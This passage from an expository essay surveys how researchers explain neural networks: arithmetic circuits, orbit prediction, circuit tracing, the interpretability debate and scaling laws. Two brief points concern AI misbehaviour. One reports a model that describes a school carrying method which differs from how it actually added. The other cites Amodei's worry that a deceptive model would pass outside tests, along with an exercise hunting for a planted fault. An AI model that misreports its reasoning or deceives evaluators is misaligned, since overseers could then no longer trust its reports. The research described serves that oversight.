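They also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming that the units compute sines and cosines. For a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by more than 10% of its own value. Doubling the modulus raises the number of frequencies required by less than one. In their trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically with the modulus, whether the networks used the Clock, the Pizza or no attention step.

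Whether the networks have learned the same solution therefore depends on what we want to explain. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza helps predict which sums will be difficult for a network, while the abstract version explains why such different networks all succeed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) says the circular arrangement appears reliably across studies of this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes it to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights determine which frequencies survive training.

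### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four of them answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, about 200 units in each of 16 later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given arithmetic operation.

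Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of these units as following narrow rules. One unit responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another kind responds when the first number is even. No single unit computes 158, but it gets the highest score because many rules each favour it slightly. The researchers call this a *bag of heuristics*, and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorised answers.

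The language model's method resembles the abstract algorithm for modular addition in that each unit narrows the answer down to a set. If one unit favours results between 150 and 180 and another favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both. However, no theorem guarantees that the language model's sets will leave the right number, and sometimes they don't. Nikankin and colleagues expected errors to occur where too few rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong. The combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker in those cases.

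They also tested the rules by removing units. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots of its training, removing 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy on the matching sums to almost zero, while removing the same number at random reduced it far less. This is good evidence that the rules produce the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the rules have no simpler account, because the researchers chose the categories by looking at plots, and they warn that people may impose their own concepts on a model this way. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one symbol, so it can't easily use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

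Later studies have found more structure in how models do arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds groups of units that each handle one digit position, and concludes that the models use more than heuristics. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model above. In that model, 28 units in one layer handle both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

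These findings don't necessarily conflict. A unit that reads off part of a helix could look like a rule about a range of numbers when someone plots its activity. Nikankin and colleagues had already accepted that trigonometric features were part of the mechanism, though they thought it also involved many other rules. *Modular Arithmetic* notes that researchers still lack a unified account. Marr warned against settling for a collection of processes when a simple theory might exist. His warning seems to apply here, since the collection looked less miscellaneous after only a year or two of further study.

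### Planets without gravity

Orbits are closer to the kind of problem scientists want networks to solve. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling bodies. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's law.

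The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The simulations ignored the pull between planets. The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, received the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

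Accuracy like this doesn't show whether the network uses anything like mass or force. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed an *inductive bias probe*, which is meant to reveal a network's inductive bias by giving it very little data and observing how it generalizes.

1. They choose a theory to test and list the quantities that determine everything else in it, which together make up the *state*. For planets, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
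2. They make up many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. They train a separate copy of the network a little further on each data set, a step known as fine-tuning, and record its predictions for other cases.
4. They compare those predictions across the data sets. If the network relies on the state, it should treat two cases alike when their states match, and usually differently when their states differ.

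The orbit experiment used 100 data sets with 100 examples each and compared the network with a simple model that had direct access to the state. The network did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict force itself. They first trained it on 1% of the correct forces for our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits the predictions, using a fixed set of operations. Here the set was addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines. Newton's law needs only multiplication and a reciprocal. In the table, r is the distance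 between the two bodies and m₁ and m₂ are their masses.

| Data | Force is proportional to | Missing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² | None |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | r, m₂ |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | r, m₂ |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) | r, m₁ |

These formulas are far from Newton's law. The one for sample 2 always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, so the force varies by less than a factor of two. Under Newton's law, distance alone makes the force almost 20,000 times stronger in the closest simulated orbits than in the widest.

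Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I think this goes a little too far. The five samples are random selections of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned network, and fitting short formulas to bad predictions could easily produce a different meaningless formula each time. The table does show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues checked that the search could find the law by applying it to a simple model given the true state, and it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

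The test may also have been unfair. The network was given only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred how strong the force on a planet should be. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two correct values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to predict. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The formula they recovered was m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

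Vafa and colleagues' experiments on the board game Othello suggest what a network may learn instead of the state. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. But when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. This makes sense, because distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves doesn't help a network that only has to predict legal moves. What the networks learned was still useful. After fine-tuning, a transformer could tell which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

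### When the network finds forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed on orbits because it lacked three fairly general assumptions. The first is that nearby positions are similar. Rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values had turned it into an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which values were neighbours, and it never learned this well. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted to match a known quantity, and R² measures how close the match is, with 1 being perfect. Liu and colleagues probed the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and got an R² of only 0.86 for the coordinates. A network that represents a planet's position only roughly can't calculate 1/r² accurately.

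Vafa and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy, ordinary continuous coordinates, and found that they worked worse than rounded ones. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that accumulate as the network builds on its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They built in a second assumption, that past positions may be slightly wrong, by adding random noise to the training inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than rounded ones for every amount of data they tried.

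With 100 past positions as input, the network still found something closer to Kepler's law than to Newton's. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues then added the third assumption, that the near future depends only on the recent past, by limiting the input to the last two positions. R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

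The falling body shows why two positions are enough to predict the next. For equal time steps, the next position is twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. If the body has fallen 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two, this gives 2 × 19.6 − 4.9 + 9.8 = 44.1 metres after three. The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed, and the last depends on the force. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit a curve through them and extend it.

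The network with the longer input also predicted orbits better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone following Breiman's advice to compare the two on held-back cases would therefore have chosen the one without the forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network might do better in unfamiliar conditions.

They also succeeded on an easier problem. Each simulated system had one planet, and the star always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The network may also have learned less than the probe results suggest. By the rule above, the force is close to a fixed weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe could therefore recover the force's direction and components from any layer that held all three positions accurately, even if the network never used force as a separate quantity.

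Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat the earlier result as a limit on transformers in general. The assumptions that Liu and colleagues added are much weaker than Newton's law and more like convolution, which modern networks still used in Sutton's account of the bitter lesson.

### Getting a formula out

Liu and colleagues found a quantity inside their network but didn't extract a law from it. According to Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues (2023) had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from a graph neural network trained on orbital data. Lemos and colleagues assumed more physics at the start than Liu and colleagues did. A graph neural network typically applies the same small function to every pair of bodies and adds up the results. They also built in Newton's laws of motion, so the network didn't have to learn how a force changes a planet's path.

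People had already divided the problem into parts and stated how the parts combine. The network only had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on a few quantities, which is a small enough problem for symbolic regression. Liu and colleagues place this work in the same tradition as a 2020 study by Miles Cranmer and colleagues, and say that such methods usually assume some structure in advance, such as symmetry or a limit on how many quantities interact. They still consider extracting clean laws from general-purpose networks an unsolved problem.

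Modular addition needed less help, but it was an unusually favourable case. Nanda and colleagues could test the network on every possible input, and its internal values were sines and cosines, which mathematicians have studied for centuries. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that an equally exact analysis would be hard for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some have no known algorithm of this sort to compare with the network. Even for addition, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network.

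Researchers therefore seem most likely to recover a formula from a network when its computation depends on a few quantities that already have names. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Liu and colleagues probed for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along an ellipse's long axis, because physicists already use it to describe orbits. The inductive bias probe also needs a theory to test, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. If a network had solved the orbits with a useful quantity that no physicist had thought of, researchers using either method would have concluded that it had failed to find the law. For a problem without a known law, researchers would have to propose the quantities before testing for them, and the network might have billions of parameters instead of one layer.

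## Explaining large networks by their parts and by laws of training

Companies train large language models on text, and nobody has a law of text to compare the result with. Researchers have applied the reductionist method to these networks anyway, in two ways. Some look for the parts inside a trained network, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Others look for laws of training, which describe averages over a whole network.

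### From curve detectors to mixed-up units

The early successes came from vision networks. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its units seemed to respond to curves. Olah's team traced these units' connections back towards the image and found that units for small edges feed units for lines, which feed the units for curves. Researchers call a group of connected parts with an identifiable job a *circuit*. The curve circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe its algorithm.

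To check whether the units were responding to particular curved objects, the team also tried artificial images with different colours and fills, and the units still responded to the curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, using only what the team had worked out, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did. This is analysis followed by synthesis, as Newton wanted, and few explanations of networks have passed a test this demanding.

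Language models turned out to be harder, because most of their units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units have to represent dogs, taxes and rain. The network can use the activity pattern (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the current activity by that concept's pattern, adds the two products and treats a negative result as zero. If the text is about dogs, the readings for dogs, taxes and rain are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If it is about both dogs and taxes, the readings for those two concepts fall to 0.5. The scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but neither unit stands for a single concept.

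A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to undo this mixing. It turns the activity of a layer, x, into a much longer list of numbers, a, and then uses the list to compute an approximation of x, written x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣaᵢ. The second term penalises active entries, so nearly all entries are zero for any given text. The entries are called *features*, and many respond to something recognisable. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives the example of a feature for genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic, the company he runs, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The feature evidently affected what the model wrote and wasn't just a pattern that researchers had noticed.

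A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy of x. Features may also be the wrong shape for what the network represents. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model decides where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position along a curve, and each feature they found covered a stretch of that curve. A list of those features would make one continuous quantity look like many separate parts.

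### Tracing a single answer

A list of parts doesn't explain a network until someone knows how the parts interact. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that this is difficult with sparse autoencoders, because each feature typically combines a very large number of units, and each unit has its own nonlinear response. They used *transcoders* instead, which imitate what a layer does to its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method on this idea:

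1. They train a transcoder to imitate the layers of simple units in a language model, with few features active at a time. Each feature can contribute to all the later layers, which shortens the circuits. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million features.
2. They choose one prompt and replace the model's layers with the transcoder. They add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the output exactly matches the original, and hold the attention patterns at their original values for that prompt.
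3. The influence of one feature on another is now its activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of these influences. If two features with activities of 2 and 3 have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1.0 and −0.6, which gives an input of 0.4.
4. They draw the features as points and the influences as arrows. This is an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least to the answer.
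5. A person looks at examples of text that activate each remaining feature, labels it, and groups similar features together.
6. They change some of those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums of roughly 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. If the rough estimate is accurate to within a few units, 95 is the only number that fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its output described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The model had presumably learned that explanation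 from text, separately from the method it used.

This is a classic explanation because it states what each part contributes and how those contributions together determine the answer. It resembles the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found in other models, but adds the connections between them. The same last-digit features were active in tables and references without a plus sign, so the circuit is used for more than one kind of question.

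In another example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised "Austin" as a continuation of that sentence should not have done this. The graph also shows a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so two-step reasoning and memorisation each explain part of the answer.

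In one rhyming poem, after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. Changing those features at the line break altered the final word of the next line, while changing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers had expected the model to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder misses some of the words it plans.

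### How much of an answer a graph explains

Researchers can't test whether an explanation of a network is complete as clearly as they can check the steps of a proof, so they use several partial tests.

| Test | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the replacement choose the same next word as the original? | Yes for 50% of test prompts, in an 18-layer model without error nodes | It may reach the same word in a different way |
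| How much does a simplified graph keep? | With a tenth as many points, it explains about 20% less of the behaviour | Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain |
| Do changes to the original model have the predicted effects? | Generally, with some deviations | Other mechanisms may also contribute |
| Do the researchers find the account satisfying? | For about a quarter of the prompts they tried | This is their own judgement |
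| Can someone rebuild the part by hand? | Yes for InceptionV1's curve detectors | It is one circuit in a vision network |

The 50% figure comes from deliberately harder prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But the error nodes that make a graph match its prompt exactly have no interpretation, so an exact match doesn't mean that the graph explains the whole computation.

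The tests that change the original model also need some care. With the technique that Lindsey and colleagues use, some of the predicted effects on features in earlier layers are guaranteed, so they provide no evidence. The effect on the model's actual answer is the best check, as the researchers acknowledge. A transcoder may also distort the order of the steps. Its features can act on any later layer, and training rewards it for using few of them, so it may replace a two-step computation with a direct link. The graph would then predict the right answer but leave out the intermediate step.

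The graphs don't explain attention, which is a larger gap. They show what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues asked for the abbreviation of an invented body called the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" appeared to have little effect. They suspect that it mainly affected which words the model attended to, and their method doesn't explain that.

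Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. But even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on a prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say they chose their examples because the method worked on them. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the two papers, the researchers write that they don't understand how models do most of what they do.

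### Networks that come apart more easily

Researchers can also train a network so that its parts interact less. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest networks. They then removed as many units as possible while keeping the network good at a chosen task, and measured the size of the remaining circuit. At the same overall level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in ordinary ones.

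One task was to close quoted text with the matching type of quotation mark. In the circuit the researchers found, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step later finds the opening mark and copies its type. A programmer might have written a similar procedure. Herbert Simon had argued that people can understand systems whose parts interact weakly, and the researchers deliberately produced such a system.

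However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of similar ability, and they don't know how to keep the circuits simple in much larger networks. An ordinary network may also solve the same task differently, as the two algorithms for modular addition showed. The experiment therefore shows that some tasks have a readable solution, but not how the models people actually use solve them.

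### The dispute over looking for parts

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argues for much more interpretability research. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but don't design what comes out. He argues that testing a model from outside can't rule out deception, since a deceptive model would try to pass the tests. He hopes for an equivalent of the MRI scan that could find such faults directly, and expects one within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

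As part of his evidence, he notes that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3%. Anthropic had found far fewer circuits. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is more relevant than the number of features because it shows that knowing a model's parts can help someone find a fault they didn't know about, though it doesn't show how much the tools added to ordinary testing.

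A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the approach is mistaken. They regard networks as complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any summary would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

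The comparison with weather doesn't settle much by itself. In Herbert Simon's account, weak connections between groups of parts make a system easy to divide, so much depends on whether those connections in a network have a combined effect too large to ignore. The point about compression is stronger for a whole model than for one circuit, since the curve detector's 50,000 parameters turned out to have a short description. But the objection about unusual cases seems right, because someone who knows that a model adds by combining a rough estimate with the last digit still can't say which sums it will get wrong.

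Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed:

- Researchers found sentences that strongly activated a unit in the language model BERT and seemed to have a common theme. With a different collection of sentences, the theme disappeared.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Some maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the trained network with random values.
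- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. A slight change in the format of the task made those units less effective.

These results give good reason to distrust an explanation that nobody has tested by changing the network. They cast less doubt on circuits that have passed such a test, and a saliency map doesn't identify a network's internal parts. The result for Chinchilla is more worrying, because the researchers looked for a mechanism and found something that held only for a narrow version of the task.

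In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers decided to prioritize other interpretability work over sparse autoencoders. They had tested whether autoencoder features helped detect harmful intent in what users wrote, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training. They expected the features to help because a feature for harm should ignore irrelevant details, but a linear probe of the model's raw activity did better. They still thought the features might be useful for exploring a model. The comparison was a fair test of whether the features were useful for this one task, but it can't show that networks have no meaningful parts, because the autoencoder may have lost information that the probe could still use.

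Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns across many units that correlate with a general property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. In support, they note that models often keep the same overall behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests that organisation matters more than any one component. The method can give people some control over a model without an explanation of how it works. Whether it is an alternative to mechanistic interpretability depends on how broadly that term is defined. Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic interpretability, because they allow a part to be a pattern spread over many units.

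Kästner and Crook also criticise the habit of developing separate explanation methods for separate situations, which they call "divide and conquer". One such method shows a rejected applicant what to change in an application. These methods answer narrow questions and don't enable anyone to predict how a system will behave in new conditions. Kästner and Crook do support dividing a network into parts, and they want researchers to work as biologists do, by proposing what a part does, locating it, manipulating it and putting the results together.

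The evidence for explaining networks by their parts includes work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image wouldn't explain why it outweighed the fruit.

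They answer the objection about complexity by pointing out that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so nobody has to study every parameter separately. Researchers also have advantages over neuroscientists, since they know every connection and can repeat any experiment exactly. Kästner and Crook treat the divisibility of a network as a matter of degree that researchers can settle only by trying to divide it. This is better than declaring in advance that networks are or aren't reducible. However, a failed attempt would prove very little, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong parts.

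### A law for the average

Laws of training avoid the problem of choosing parts. The best-known ones predict a language model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, models predict *tokens*, which may be pieces of words.) In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

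L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss remaining even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a published graph and found that the constants didn't fit it. Margins of error as narrow as the original ones would also have required over 600,000 experiments. Members of the DeepMind team traced the mistake to a fitting program that had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants compare as follows.

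| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reduction from doubling the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Reduction from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The original and corrected constants predict similar losses but lead to different advice. Doubling the parameters takes about as much computation as doubling the data, so a company with a fixed budget should balance the two gains. The original constants imply that Chinchilla should have been smaller and had more data, while the corrected ones imply that DeepMind had the balance about right, as its other calculations had suggested. The episode also shows the value of explicit formulation, because outsiders found the mistake from a formula, five constants and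 a graph, without retraining any models.

However, the law predicts only the average loss. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data, which takes a hundred times the computation to train, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.89. The typical probability of the right word (e^−L) rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. The formula doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better spelling, better arithmetic or knowing more about Dallas.

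A model could learn an entire skill with hardly any effect on its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would reduce the average loss by more than 30 times as much.

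Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this often depends on the scoring method. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets a ten-digit answer right about 11% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 60% of the time. The steady improvement looks like a jump because an answer with nine correct digits counts as wrong. This makes some of the surprises less mysterious, but researchers still have to measure the success rate for each digit, since the law for the average loss doesn't supply it.

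### A mechanics of learning

Some theorists think that scaling laws are early pieces of a general theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this theory *learning mechanics*. They argue that networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because they are opaque, since researchers know the equations that govern training and can measure every weight at every step. They expect the theory to predict averages over the network, as statistical mechanics does for a gas, rather than describe everything.

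They have five kinds of evidence, beginning with cases that can be solved exactly. One of the simplest is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Let u be the product of the two weights and s the value of u that best fits the data. If the weights start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, u changes at the rate du/dt = 2u(s − u). It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, a component with s = 4 gets halfway to its target at time 1.04, and one with s = 1 at time 3.45. A network with both components therefore learns the strong pattern (s = 4) first, then seems to make little progress for a while before it learns the weak one (s = 1). Researchers often see the same order in ordinary networks, which learn simple functions before complicated ones.

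The theorists also study networks with infinitely many units per layer, just as physicists simplify a gas by imagining infinitely many molecules. In the first version of this limit, each weight hardly moved during training, which made the mathematics manageable. But the network's internal representations hardly changed either, so the theory left out what makes deep learning interesting. Scaling down the network's output more strongly gives a different limit in which the representations do change, but the mathematics is harder.

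Their third line of evidence is a set of simple empirical laws, which includes the scaling laws. Another of these laws concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a valley shaped like ½λx², where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with step size η takes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If η is 0.1 and λ is 15, x halves and changes sign at each step, so it converges to zero. If λ is 25, x grows by half each time and diverges. The boundary is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. In many networks that train successfully, the sharpest curvature climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising (the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions), but they don't yet have a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

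The fourth line of evidence is already useful to engineers. The best step size normally changes with the width of a network, so finding it for a large network takes a lot of computation. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings so that the best value stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Finally, different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise, which suggests that much of what they learn depends on the data rather than the details of the network. But how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how researchers compare them.

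Simon and colleagues also answer critics who say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that large networks are recent and that major sciences have taken decades too. They accept that a theory of language models from first principles is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful before then, as the theory about step sizes was. Some critics say that the missing theory is about data, and Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs one of those as well. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think that human experts will stay involved, and that people who have to oversee AI need a theory they can understand.

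These replies show that the project is reasonable, but not that it will succeed. It still has far to go. For example, nobody can yet reliably calculate α and β in the scaling laws from the data and the network's design, so these laws are closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Nguyen (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*: the regularities of deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts on a falling body also keeps the Moon in orbit. The rule for step sizes carries over from small networks to large ones, but this is a modest range by the standards of physics.

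### Which level to explain

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that a description of units and weights reveals relatively little about what a network does as a learner, and that describing the learning problem is often more informative. He is interested in human learning, and comparing humans with networks at this level doesn't require brains to resemble transformers.

On his account, most of the famous systems depend on *supervised learning*, training towards known answers, or targets, as the falling-body learner did. People once thought this method was narrow because someone had to supply the targets, such as labels on photographs of cats. The breakthroughs came when researchers found other sources of targets. In a language model, the next word of the text can serve as the target. For other problems, researchers have to construct the targets through further computation,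 which takes more ingenuity. Rothschild thinks faster hardware and more data would have achieved little without this work.

In machine learning, people formulate the learning problem with great care but leave the solution unstated. The problem doesn't determine the solution. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that solve the same problem, and Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits very accurately without learning Newton's law. Rothschild places his own account at Marr's highest level, which concerns what a system computes and why.

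Simon and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. Biology has well-established connections with physics and chemistry, but the equivalent connections for networks are mostly missing. Theorists have begun to derive the sines and cosines that small networks use for modular addition from the way those networks learn. Nobody has done the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its developers know the rule that adjusted its weights, and researchers can trace how it adds 36 and 59, but no law of training explains why it learned to add that way.

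## Weather forecasting and protein structure before and after learned models

Weather forecasters and protein scientists used methods based on physical laws long before anyone trained a network on their data. The old and new methods now predict the same things, such as the temperature in London in three days, so people can compare them without looking inside the network. In *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, Gross calls the older models process-based and the newer ones data-driven.

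### Forecasting from equations

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued that a forecaster needs to know, accurately enough, the current state of the atmosphere and the laws by which one state leads to the next. He described the air at each point by seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind. He listed seven equations from mechanics and thermodynamics that connect them. With as many equations as unknowns, it should be possible to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's, but nobody could solve the equations exactly.

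The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson replaced the differential equations of the atmosphere with arithmetic in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He divided the air into cells and time into short steps, then calculated how each cell changes from the values around it. In the simplest case, wind carries temperature along according to the equation ∂T/∂t = −u ∂T/∂x, where T is the temperature, u is the wind speed, t is time and x is the distance downwind. Suppose one cell is at 10 degrees, the next cell, 100 km to the east, is at 15, and the wind blows from the west at 36 km an hour. In one hour the eastern cell cools by 36 × 5/100, or 1.8 degrees, to 13.2. The forecaster then starts the next hour from the new temperatures.

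Richardson tried the full method by hand on a forecast for central Europe for 20 May 1910. He calculated that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of total atmospheric pressure, but it hardly changed. Richardson had written down every step, so decades later the meteorologist Peter Lynch could repeat the calculation and trace the error to small imbalances between the starting winds and pressures. Once Lynch smoothed the starting data, the same method gave a sensible forecast.

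Modern physics-based forecasts work in much the same way, but with smaller cells. Many clouds are still smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified rules, called parameterizations, which they partly fit to observations. Even physics-based forecasts therefore use some rules that nobody has derived from the laws of physics.

### Forecasting from examples

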